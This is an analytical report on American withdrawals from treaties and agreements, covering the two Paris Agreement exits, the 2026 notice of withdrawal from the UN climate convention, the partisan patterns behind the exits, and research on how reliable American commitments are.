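The United States deposited its acceptance on 3 September 2016. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined. Trump won the presidential election four days later.

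### Article 28 and the two exits

Under Article 28, a party must wait three years after the agreement enters into force for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and the withdrawal takes effect at least one year after that notice. The climate convention has the same waiting and notice periods.

| | First Paris exit | Second Paris exit | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 | 1994 |
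| Earliest possible notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 | 1997 |
| Trump's announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

Trump announced the first exit in June 2017 but could not give notice for another 29 months. His administration gave notice on the first permitted day, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after the 2020 election.

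Trump could have left the Paris Agreement sooner by withdrawing from the climate convention. Article 28 also provides that a party leaving the convention leaves Paris with it, and the convention's waiting period had run out in 1997. If Trump had given notice under the convention in June 2017, the United States would have been out of both by June 2018. But his first administration chose to stay in the convention and took a constructive part in its meetings, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Article 28 therefore explains the length of the first exit only because Trump was unwilling, at that point, to leave the convention too.

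By 2025 the three-year waiting period no longer prevented the United States from withdrawing. Article 28 doesn't say whether a country that leaves and rejoins must wait again, but even if it must, the new period had ended 11 months before Trump took office. The United States still had to give a year's notice. Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 declared that the United States would consider its withdrawal effective as soon as it gave notice, but the United Nations recorded the exit as taking effect a year after the notice, as Article 28 requires.

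A three-year waiting period before withdrawal restrains the next president only if the current one joins late in a term. Obama joined in his last months in office, so the three years covered most of Trump's first term. Biden rejoined at the start of his term, so the three years ran out while he was still president. If Biden had waited to rejoin, the agreement would have had more protection from his successor, but the United States would have stayed outside it for longer.

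### Returning in 30 days

Re-entry means becoming a party again after a withdrawal has taken effect. It differs from canceling a withdrawal notice before it takes effect, as Biden did with the World Health Organization. Biden signed a new acceptance of the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2021, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, on 19 February, after 107 days outside the agreement.

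Obama had joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement, so his successors treated membership as a matter for the president. This allowed Trump to leave without consulting Congress and Biden to return quickly.

Joining the Paris Agreement by executive agreement made more difference to the US return than to the US exit. A Senate vote in 2016 probably would not have kept Trump in the agreement, just as the Senate's approval of the ABM Treaty did not keep Bush in that treaty. But a vote might have made it harder for Biden to rejoin.

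Rejoining the agreement did not make American pledges more stable. Under Obama, the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. In April 2021, Biden pledged a cut of 50 to 52 percent by 2030, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In 2024, his administration added a pledge of 61 to 66 percent by 2035. Trump gave notice of withdrawal shortly afterward.

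Some Republicans want to make another return harder. John Barrasso's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any international climate agreement, including Paris, but would not restrict leaving one. It would also bar federal spending on agreements that lack the Senate's consent. The bill went to committee on 28 January 2026, according to BillTrack50, and is unlikely to pass in the Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027.

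### The 66 organizations and the climate convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. They included the climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science body) and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had requested in February 2025. The White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), that the organizations no longer served American interests.

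The number 66 is a poor measure of how many treaties the United States was leaving, because some entries are UN offices or programs, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, that a country does not join by treaty. The climate panel has no formal procedure for leaving. For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as no longer participating or paying, as far as the law allowed.

The climate convention is a treaty, however, so staying away from meetings would not have ended American membership. For seven weeks it was unclear whether Trump would give formal notice of withdrawal. He did so on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations recorded that the withdrawal would take effect on 27 February 2027. The United States therefore remains a party as of December 2026. It would be the first country to leave the convention.

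The Senate had consented to the convention in 1992 without opposition. As with the arms treaties, it is unsettled whether a president can end such a treaty alone, but in this case Congress has passed no law restricting withdrawal.

In practice, the United States had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the talks and did not file its required emissions report. It had also said it would stop funding the convention's secretariat, which normally gets about 22 percent of its core budget from the United States. Paul Watkinson, a French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that leaving formally would not change what the United States was likely to do.

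The formal exit from the convention matters more for a future president, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Once the exit takes effect, a president who wants to return to Paris will first have to rejoin the convention, which Biden did not have to do in 2021.

### Could a later president rejoin?

Under international law, the way back is simple. A country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its acceptance, and a party to Paris 30 days after depositing another. A president who took office in January 2029 could complete both steps within 120 days, as Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

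American law is less clear. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security that the Senate's 1992 consent is still in effect. They reason that the Senate authorized the president to make the United States a party, and that a president's decision to leave did not repeal that authority. Nevitt and Patel agree, noting that nothing in the 1992 resolution limits the consent to one uninterrupted membership.

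Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School thinks the case for rejoining without a new vote is "very strong." She cites the International Labour Organization, which the United States moved to leave under President Ford and rejoined under President Carter without asking Congress. She also cites UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which the United States has left and rejoined more than once. These precedents are helpful but not exact, because Congress had authorized membership of both bodies by ordinary law, whereas the Senate approved the climate convention as an Article II treaty.

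Others are less confident. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Gerrard says that nobody has decided whether the withdrawal canceled the Senate's consent. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes the Senate would have to vote again, so she sees "no way back now" into the climate treaties. Winning over two thirds of the Senate would be very hard because the parties are so divided on climate.

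A president might also ask Congress to approve a return by ordinary law, or might claim independent constitutional authority to rejoin. Congress could complicate any of these routes by canceling the 1992 consent.

The argument that the Senate's original consent to a treaty survives withdrawal remains untested. Galbraith (2021) proposed it in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* as a way for Biden to rejoin that treaty, but Biden did not use it.

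A president determined to rejoin the climate convention would probably succeed, because opponents would face many of the same obstacles in court as people who challenge a withdrawal. But a later president could easily undo such a return. If the United States rejoined the convention and the Paris Agreement by May 2029, any new waiting periods would end by May 2032, and a different president taking office in January 2033 could give notice of withdrawal immediately.

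### What the other parties did

No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). That November, at the annual UN climate summit, 194 countries declared that the agreement was working and resolved to go further, according to UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). Russia, by contrast, suspended the INF Treaty on the same day as the United States and later withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty after the United States did.

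The design of the Paris Agreement helps explain the difference. A country limits its weapons under an arms treaty because its rival does the same, whereas each country in the Paris Agreement decides its own contribution based on its circumstances. One country's exit does not release the others or change their targets, and a government that builds solar plants because they are cheap has no reason to stop when the United States leaves.

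It is harder to say whether the exits made other countries less ambitious. A UN review in 2022, after the United States had left and returned, found that 74 percent of the parties with new or updated plans had strengthened them. By November 2024, before Trump ordered the second exit, the UN was reporting that the plans as a whole had stagnated. By October 2026, about two thirds of countries had submitted new plans. Together, these plans would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The programme's most ambitious scenario requires a 45 percent cut.

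Those plans are weak, but nobody has shown how much the American exit contributed. The number of countries still in the agreement doesn't measure the exit's effect either, since a government can easily stay in while promising very little.

Other governments have also changed how they cooperate. In 2018 the European Commission announced that the European Union would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement. In June 2026 China, the European Union and Canada hosted a climate meeting in Brussels without the United States. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reported that China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there that the work would not stop or slow because some countries stayed away. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the missing American contributions to the convention's budget.

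Many negotiators seem to expect the United States to come back eventually. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in January 2026 that "the doors remain open." Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that some participants at the November 2026 summit in Turkey were already discussing a possible return after the 2028 election. John Kerry, Biden's former climate envoy, thought other countries would welcome the Americans if they showed no arrogance and were ready to work. *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*, in the magazine Resources, predicts that uncertainty about American commitment will last for the foreseeable future.

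The United States can still influence climate talks from outside. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs, and their negotiators with the loss of visas, if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions. Governments postponed the plan.

### Leaving the agreement and abandoning the policy

Domestic policy has affected American emissions much more than membership in the Paris Agreement has. The agreement did not prevent Trump from repealing climate policies, and withdrawal did not by itself end any domestic policy.

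The timing helps separate the effects of domestic policy from those of leaving the agreement. Congress cut back Biden's clean energy subsidies in July 2025, while the United States was still a party. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, more than any other country's, according to the UN findings in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The report attributed the rise to higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. The administration had also ordered some coal plants to stay open longer than planned, according to NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026).

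In February 2026, the month after the exit, the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which allowed it to repeal emissions standards for new vehicles, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Policies & action*. The decision concerned the agency's powers under American law, which did not depend on membership of the Paris Agreement.

In its 2024 annual estimate, the research firm Rhodium Group expected American emissions under current policy to be 38 to 56 percent below 2005 levels by 2035. A year later it expected a cut of only 26 to 35 percent, according to Semafor's *Trump's climate rollbacks to sharply slow US emissions cuts* (2025). Some of that change may reflect new assumptions about energy markets. But when Rhodium ran its 2025 estimate without the regulatory rollbacks, the cut was 32 to 44 percent, as Latitude Media reports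 in *Where do US emissions go from here*.

Some larger estimates combine the effects of repealing policies and missing a pledge. Carbon Brief's *Trump's big beautiful bill blows US emissions goal by 7bn tonnes* compares expected emissions up to 2030 with emissions if the United States had met Biden's target. But Biden's main climate law was expected to cut emissions by about 40 percent by 2030, well short of the 50 to 52 percent he had promised, so part of the gap would have existed without Trump. A 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that American non-participation would reduce the emissions cuts under Paris by 38 percent. It assumed that the United States abandoned its pledge while every other country kept its own, so it measured the loss of the promised cuts rather than the effect of legal membership.

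The effect of the formal exit is easier to see in forecasts based on countries' pledges. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if all countries kept their pledges, about 0.1°C more than its projection a year earlier. It attributed the increase partly to the American withdrawal, which removed the American pledge, and partly to revised emissions data. Its projection based on existing policies was still 2.8°C.

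## Whether changes of party explain the exits

Republican presidents ordered all six exits from the five agreements, each after taking over from a Democrat. George W. Bush succeeded Clinton, and Trump succeeded Obama in 2017 and Biden in 2025. This pattern doesn't show that changes of party cause exits, because every president since 1993 has succeeded a president of the other party, including in the years when the United States left none of these agreements.

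### Turnover in both directions

The presidency changed parties in 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Because every president since 1993 has succeeded one from the other party, turnover alone can't explain why exits came in some presidencies and not in others. To measure its effect, we would need to compare these presidents with some who succeeded a member of their own party, as George H. W. Bush last did in 1989.

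At least one exit followed each time Republicans took over the presidency, in 2001, 2017 and 2025. Democrats took over in 1993, 2009 and 2021 and left none of the five agreements, and Biden rejoined one. This suggests that a Republican president matters more than a change of party. But only two Republicans have been president since 1993, and Trump ordered five of the six exits, so it is hard to separate the party's influence from his.

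The timing is some further evidence, because a president who wants to undo a predecessor's work has little reason to wait. Trump announced the first Paris exit less than five months into his first term and ordered the second on the first day of his second term. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty after almost 11 months, and Trump left the Iran deal after nearly 16. But Trump took 21 months to announce that he would leave the INF Treaty and 40 months to give notice under the Open Skies Treaty. A change of party is a less convincing explanation for the Open Skies decision, which came in the last year of his term.

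### Whose agreements they were

In the table below, an agreement survived a change of party if the incoming president finished his time in office without leaving it.

| Exit | President who made or rejoined the agreement | Changes of party survived | Change of party before the exit | Time from agreement to notice or announcement of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon, Republican | 3 | Clinton to Bush, 2001 | 29 years |
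| INF Treaty | Reagan, Republican | 3 | Obama to Trump, 2017 | 31 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | G. H. W. Bush, Republican | 3 | Obama to Trump, 2017 | 28 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama, Democrat | 0 | Obama to Trump, 2017 | Under 3 years |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Obama, Democrat | 0 | Obama to Trump, 2017 | Under 2 years |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Biden, Democrat | 0 | Biden to Trump, 2025 | 4 years |

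All three treaties had already survived a change from a Democratic president to a Republican one. Reagan, who succeeded Carter in 1981, stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout his eight years in office, even though he wanted a nationwide missile shield. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty but stayed in the INF Treaty. He also stayed in the Open Skies Treaty, which entered into force on 1 January 2002, less than three weeks after he gave notice under the ABM Treaty.

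By contrast, the United States left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement under the next Republican president. The idea that changes of party explain the exits fits these two agreements much better than the treaties, although the same president withdrew from both.

Classifying a treaty by the president who signed it also hides some cooperation between the parties. George H. W. Bush signed the Open Skies Treaty, but Clinton was president when the Senate consented to it. Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Nixon completed its ratification.

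### Undoing a predecessor's work

On the day Trump left the Iran deal, Preble (2018) argued in *Can America's Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?* that the deal had probably been doomed from the start because it was Obama's and because it was with Iran. Trump had no Iranian violation to cite, and he had attacked the deal throughout his campaign.

Even so, Trump stayed in the Iran nuclear deal for more than a year. Preble thinks that Defense Secretary James Mattis and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, who both urged him to stay, probably swayed him for a time. As late as April 2018, Brian Hook of the State Department suggested that the aim was to amend the deal, not end it. By then Trump had made John Bolton his national security adviser and chosen Mike Pompeo to replace Tillerson, and both had opposed the deal for years. The same party held power in 2017 and in May 2018,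 so the choice of advisers explains the timing better than partisanship does.

Another Republican president might also have left the Iran nuclear deal, since 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in 2015 that the next president could revoke it. But opposing the deal before it took effect did not necessarily mean wanting to leave once Iran had carried out its first obligations. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the deal in 2015 but in October 2017 wanted to enforce it strictly rather than leave. The deal's legal form also made leaving easier, because Trump only had to stop renewing sanctions waivers.

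Party ideology explains more of the exit from the Paris Agreement. In 2001 George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate agreement that the Clinton administration had signed but never sent to the Senate. Bush and Trump, two very different Republicans, thus each turned against a Democrat's climate agreement soon after taking office. In May 2017, 22 Republican senators urged Trump to leave the Paris Agreement.

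However, Trump could have changed American climate policy without leaving the Paris Agreement. Leaving let him publicly repudiate Obama's policy, which supports the view that he was partly undoing an opponent's work. That motive is a weaker explanation for his later withdrawal from the UN climate convention, because George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it in 1992. Republican opposition to climate agreements hardened after that.

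### Doctrine, threats and violations

The ABM Treaty predated Clinton, so George W. Bush was not undoing his predecessor's work when he left it. Conservative Republicans had wanted a missile shield for years, and Bush had promised extensive defenses in his 2000 campaign. According to Kile, the change of administration shifted American policy from amending the treaty to leaving it.

By then both parties accepted the need for some defense against a small missile attack, but they disagreed about its size. Clinton had proposed 100 interceptors at one site in Alaska. Bush wanted a larger system that might include defenses at sea or in space, which the ABM Treaty banned. Kile cites Congressional Budget Office estimates of $23–25 billion through 2015 for Clinton's system, $43–55 billion over the same period for a separate sea-based system, and $56–68 billion through 2025 for space-based lasers.

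The threat of North Korean or Iraqi missiles helps explain why missile defense became popular, but Clinton faced much the same threat in 2000 and stayed in the treaty. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then weakened domestic opposition. Kile reports that partisan conflict largely disappeared as both parties tried to present a united front, and that Congress raised missile defense funding by $2.5 billion, to $7.78 billion. Republican doctrine is still the best explanation for the exit. If Al Gore had won the 2000 election, the United States would probably have stayed in the treaty longer.

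Party explains less about the withdrawal from the INF Treaty. The Obama administration first accused Russia of violating the treaty, and the Trump administration kept trying for almost two years to bring Russia back into compliance. A Democratic president might have chosen a different response, but would have faced the same Russian missile and Chinese buildup. Democrats had criticized the way Trump left the treaty, but in April 2024 the Biden administration sent the Philippines a land-based launcher for missiles that the treaty would have banned.

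The Open Skies exit also followed Russian violations, but less serious ones, and it divided Americans by party. In a 2020 survey, Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* gave four groups of respondents different information about the treaty. Averaged across the groups, 74.5 percent of Democrats opposed withdrawal and 67.7 percent of Republicans supported it. A Republican president had negotiated the treaty, so its origins can't explain this split. Respondents may have sided with or against Trump, or they may have disagreed about Russia or treaties in general.

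Biden chose not to seek re-entry, which suggests that party mattered less once the United States had left, though the possible need for Republican votes may also have discouraged him.

### Exits by Democrats

Democrats have also ended treaties. In December 1978 President Carter, who had succeeded a Republican, gave a year's notice that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan, which the Republican Eisenhower administration had made in 1954. Carter was completing a policy that Nixon had begun with his visit to China in 1972, even though the case looks like the later exits with the parties reversed. Beijing insisted that Washington end the treaty before the two governments established full diplomatic relations. Reagan criticized Carter's decision in the 1980 campaign but did not restore the treaty as president.

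Franklin Roosevelt had been president for six years when he gave notice in 1939 that he would end a 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. He wanted to be free to restrict exports to Japan, which was at war with China. Some Republicans had also called for ending the treaty.

In 1965 President Johnson gave notice that the United States would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines owed to injured passengers and the families of those killed. The United States had joined under Roosevelt, who was a Democrat, as were Johnson and his predecessor, Kennedy. Johnson used the threat of withdrawal to get better terms, and he canceled it in 1966, just before it was due to take effect, after airlines agreed to pay more.

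Democratic presidents continued to withdraw from agreements after the Cold War. Clinton took the United States out of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 1996, and in 2022 Biden gave notice that he would end a tax treaty with Hungary that the Carter administration had signed.

These cases show that Democrats leave agreements too. They are weaker evidence that the parties behave alike today, because a tax treaty with Hungary matters much less to American politics than a nuclear deal with Iran. Among recent disputes as important as the Iran deal, the pattern of Republican withdrawals remains.

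### Why Democrats avoid treaty votes

Obama submitted neither of his agreements to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote, and partisan politics helps explain why. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that doves, politicians who favor lower military spending, have more trouble than hawks in persuading the Senate that an arms treaty is safe. Their mathematical model starts from what a politician gains from military spending:

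(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources spent on the military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician values international influence compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher g. Suppose both countries spend 25 percent. A politician with a g of 1 would be content with that level, while one with a g of 1.44 would want 35 percent. A dove with a g of 0.64 would want to cut spending to 15 percent even if the rival cut nothing.

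A dovish president who has negotiated a good treaty has trouble convincing senators that it is good. The president knows whether the rival is likely to comply, but most senators don't, and they know that a dove might sign the treaty even if the rival were going to cheat. They are more likely to believe a hawk, who would accept cuts only if the rival could be expected to make them too.

A dovish president can solve the problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the facts, usually by promising more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can treat the hawk's endorsement as evidence that the treaty is safe even if they know about the promise, because the hawk would demand much more to endorse an unsafe one. The extra concessions a dove makes are called the ratification premium. Obama agreed to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal to get New START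 approved. Nixon also promised new weapons when he sought approval for the 1972 agreements, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration was "determined" to build them anyway.

The voting record broadly fits this account. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which won approval, and Democrats signed six, of which four did. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant. The margins differ more clearly. Every Republican senator who voted on George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty supported it, but only 32 percent supported New START.

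Polarization makes the premium larger because it widens the gap between a Democratic president and the senators whose votes decide the outcome, and because the opposition gains more by denying the president a success. Kreps and colleagues conclude that this gives Democrats more reason to avoid the two-thirds vote by using executive agreements. This would help explain why Obama's agreements were so vulnerable after 2016. He could make them without Republican votes, so they began with little Republican support, and leaving them did Trump little political harm within his own party.

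The model deals with joining treaties, but similar reasoning applies to leaving them. When a hawkish president calls a treaty unsafe, outsiders can't easily tell whether the facts have changed or the president never wanted the limits. Obama's accusation that Russia was violating the INF Treaty was more persuasive because he wanted to keep the treaty.

### Polarization and American reliability

Kenneth Schultz, one of the three scholars who developed the model, made a broader argument in a 2017 article, "The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy." According to a Niskanen Center summary, he argued that polarization makes it harder for the United States to make commitments to allies and adversaries because policy can swing sharply when a new party takes office. It also makes treaties riskier for a president to attempt and prevents the parties from agreeing on the lessons of past failures.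 A 2020 Carnegie Endowment essay that draws on Schultz's article goes further, describing commitments as expiring at the end of each administration.

That describes the Iran deal well, but it exaggerates the general problem. A Social Science Research Council essay examined 678 congressional votes on foreign policy between 1991 and 2014. At least 90 percent of Republicans opposed at least 90 percent of Democrats in only 4 percent of those votes, while 56 percent had equally strong support from both parties. These figures exclude questions that never reached a vote, and many of the votes had nothing to do with international agreements. The data also end before the Senate's September 2015 vote on the Iran deal, when all 54 Republicans and only four Democrats voted to advance the resolution against it, a split that would have met the test for strong polarization.

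The political scientist Rachel Myrick has studied how polarization might weaken the political penalties for leaving an agreement. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026) describes a survey in which she asked 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election to imagine a president responding to a crisis with a foreign adversary. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Trump. Respondents tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and disapprove of the same response by the other party's. The effect was stronger among committed partisans.

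If voters judge exits the same way, a president can leave an agreement without losing much support from his own party. The experiment did not test this directly, because it dealt with crises, not treaties. Myrick also points out that American parties are less divided over foreign policy than parties in many other democracies, including South Korea and Israel, and that defense and competition with other great powers still attract support from both parties.

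Polarization can make the United States look less reliable even when it keeps its existing promises. For *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

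Reading about policy disagreements lowered respondents' rating of the United States as a reliable future partner by 0.22 points and their support for joining it in future agreements by 0.18. It had no statistically significant effect on their confidence in existing American commitments, and reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six ratings. These are small changes in public opinion in one friendly country, and a rival government might reason differently.

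### Evidence from other countries

Cross-national research gives less support to the idea that new leaders routinely break old promises. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that when a new leader depended on different social groups from the previous one, nondemocratic governments were more likely to end an alliance early, but the change had no effect in democracies.

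In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes extended the analysis to economic sanctions, voting in the United Nations and trade. Democracies were again at least as consistent as other countries, except on trade, where new leaders with different supporters often changed policy in both kinds of country. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives two explanations for this consistency. A democratic leader needs so many supporters that some of them probably also supported the previous leader, and legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a leader who wants to change course. Trump kept the United States in NATO during his first term despite complaining about it, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

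Mattes warns that polarization could weaken both effects by leaving few voters in the middle and rewarding leaders for undoing what the other side did. The data on leadership changes end in 2018, before most of the American exits.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found no systematic link between populist or nationalist governments and withdrawal from such organizations since 1914. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when their power was declining. The dataset covers only formal organizations with at least three members and a secretariat, so it excludes agreements such as the INF Treaty and the Iran deal.

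American membership in UNESCO has only partly followed party lines. Reagan took the United States out, Clinton did not rejoin in his eight years in office, and George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, partly to win international support for the Iraq war. The partisan pattern appeared only after that, when Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump ordered another withdrawal.

The findings about democracies depend partly on institutions that can block a new leader, so they may also be a poor guide to American treaty exits. Mattes cites South Africa, where a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the country remained a member. No court has stopped an American president from leaving a treaty, and when Congress passed a law to delay the Open Skies exit, Trump ignored it.

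## How often American commitments survive

A rival deciding whether to rely on an American promise needs to know the base rate, which is the share of all comparable commitments that ended in withdrawal. The six exits from five agreements don't show this, because those agreements are famous for the withdrawals and the count leaves out commitments that survived.

The rate of withdrawal depends mainly on which surviving agreements are counted. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each went through four changes of party in the White House, the last of which brought in the president who withdrew. The Iran deal and the two periods of membership in the Paris Agreement each went through one. That makes six exits in 15 changes of party, a rate of 40 percent. The United States has stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty through eight changes of party, and including that treaty lowers the rate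 to 26 percent. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been through five, lowers it to 21 percent.

The survival rate also depends on which agreements count as comparable. A rival could compare a new American promise with international agreements in general, with arms control treaties between rivals, or only with promises that the other American political party opposed from the start.

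### International agreements in general

Withdrawal from multilateral treaties is rare across all countries and subjects. The United Nations Treaty Series records 74,255 ratifications and 572 unilateral withdrawals from 1945 through 2010, or less than one withdrawal per hundred ratifications.

Countries also rarely leave formal international organizations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022 in a dataset of 534 organizations, or three to four a year worldwide, and found no recent increase. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the exit could take effect. About half of the countries that leave an organization eventually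 rejoin it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also note that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and that only a handful of them were among the 66 bodies Trump ordered it to leave in January 2026. The largest and most powerful, such as the World Bank, were not on the list. But their count of withdrawals ends in 2022, so it can't show whether Trump's second term has broken the pattern.

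These low withdrawal rates would not reassure a rival much. Most treaties require little that governments would not do anyway, so governments have no strong reason to leave them. Commitments can also end without a withdrawal. Of the 561 international organizations that states have created since 1815, 218 no longer exist.

### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the law professor Julian Nyarko tested whether the legal form of an American agreement predicts how long it lasts. Nyarko studied agreements made by the United States between 1982 and 2012 that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of binding agreements. He followed each agreement from one edition to the next and counted it as ended when it disappeared from the list.

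The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The method counts agreements still in force when the study ended as having lasted at least that long. Nyarko could therefore compare the chance that a treaty would drop off the list in a given year with the chance that an executive agreement of the same age would.

Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The difference remained after Nyarko accounted for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. Cambridge University Press' *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a summary for general readers, likens the treaty to a "pinky promise" and warns that abandoning treaties would deprive American officials of a way to show how serious they are. On this view, a president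 who goes to the trouble of winning a two-thirds vote in the Senate signals that the United States means to keep its word.

Other scholars doubted that Nyarko's study had measured reliability. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that it ignored how long the parties intended each agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods, adjusting the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would treat agreements like these as a series of short-lived commitments, even though the cooperation continued for years and both governments benefited from revising the terms.

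Koremenos supported this with a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among the U.S. agreements, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term. So at least part of the difference that Nyarko found probably exists because some agreements ended on schedule.

Swaine pointed out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have left, or the two may have agreed on something better. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades while one side violates it or both forget about it.

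Another difficulty is that nobody assigns legal forms to agreements at random. Swaine suggested that presidents may choose the treaty form when they are already confident of approval, and that senators may insist on it for agreements with large benefits or costs. Both kinds of agreement might last longer for reasons unrelated to the Senate's vote. Nyarko's controls account for some of these differences but not for those that no dataset records, such as how much support an agreement had when the president chose its form. Nyarko was cautious about claiming that the treaty form itself makes agreements last longer.

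Swaine found that other governments seldom demand that American promises take the form of a treaty, though they would have good reason to if that form made the promises noticeably more reliable. The American Senate, not Moscow, insisted on a treaty for both SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, although scholars often cite them as examples of other governments demanding one.

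Nyarko's finding is good evidence that agreements made as treaties tend to stay in force longer, but much weaker evidence that sending a particular agreement to the Senate would make it last longer. The study also leaves out political commitments such as the Iran deal, because *Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements.

### Arms control with Moscow

The record looks worse for agreements that limited the weapons of the United States and its main nuclear rival. Six agreements between Washington and Moscow have limited their nuclear forces or missile defenses: the SALT I Interim Agreement, the ABM and INF treaties, START, the Moscow Treaty and New START. None is still in force. Nine multilateral arms control treaties that both countries joined did much better.

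| Type of agreement | Total | United States withdrew | Expired or replaced | United States suspended | Still in force for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country limits on nuclear forces or missile defenses | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilateral arms control treaties | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The seven surviving treaties are the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Environmental Modification Convention, which bans manipulating the environment for military purposes. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty. In December 2023 it suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which covers tanks and other heavy weapons, a month after Russia left it.

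The multilateral treaties probably lasted longer partly because they constrained the United States less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States keep its nuclear weapons while almost every other country promised not to acquire any. In return, the United States promised not to help others get them and to negotiate toward disarmament. No American president has had much reason to withdraw from it.

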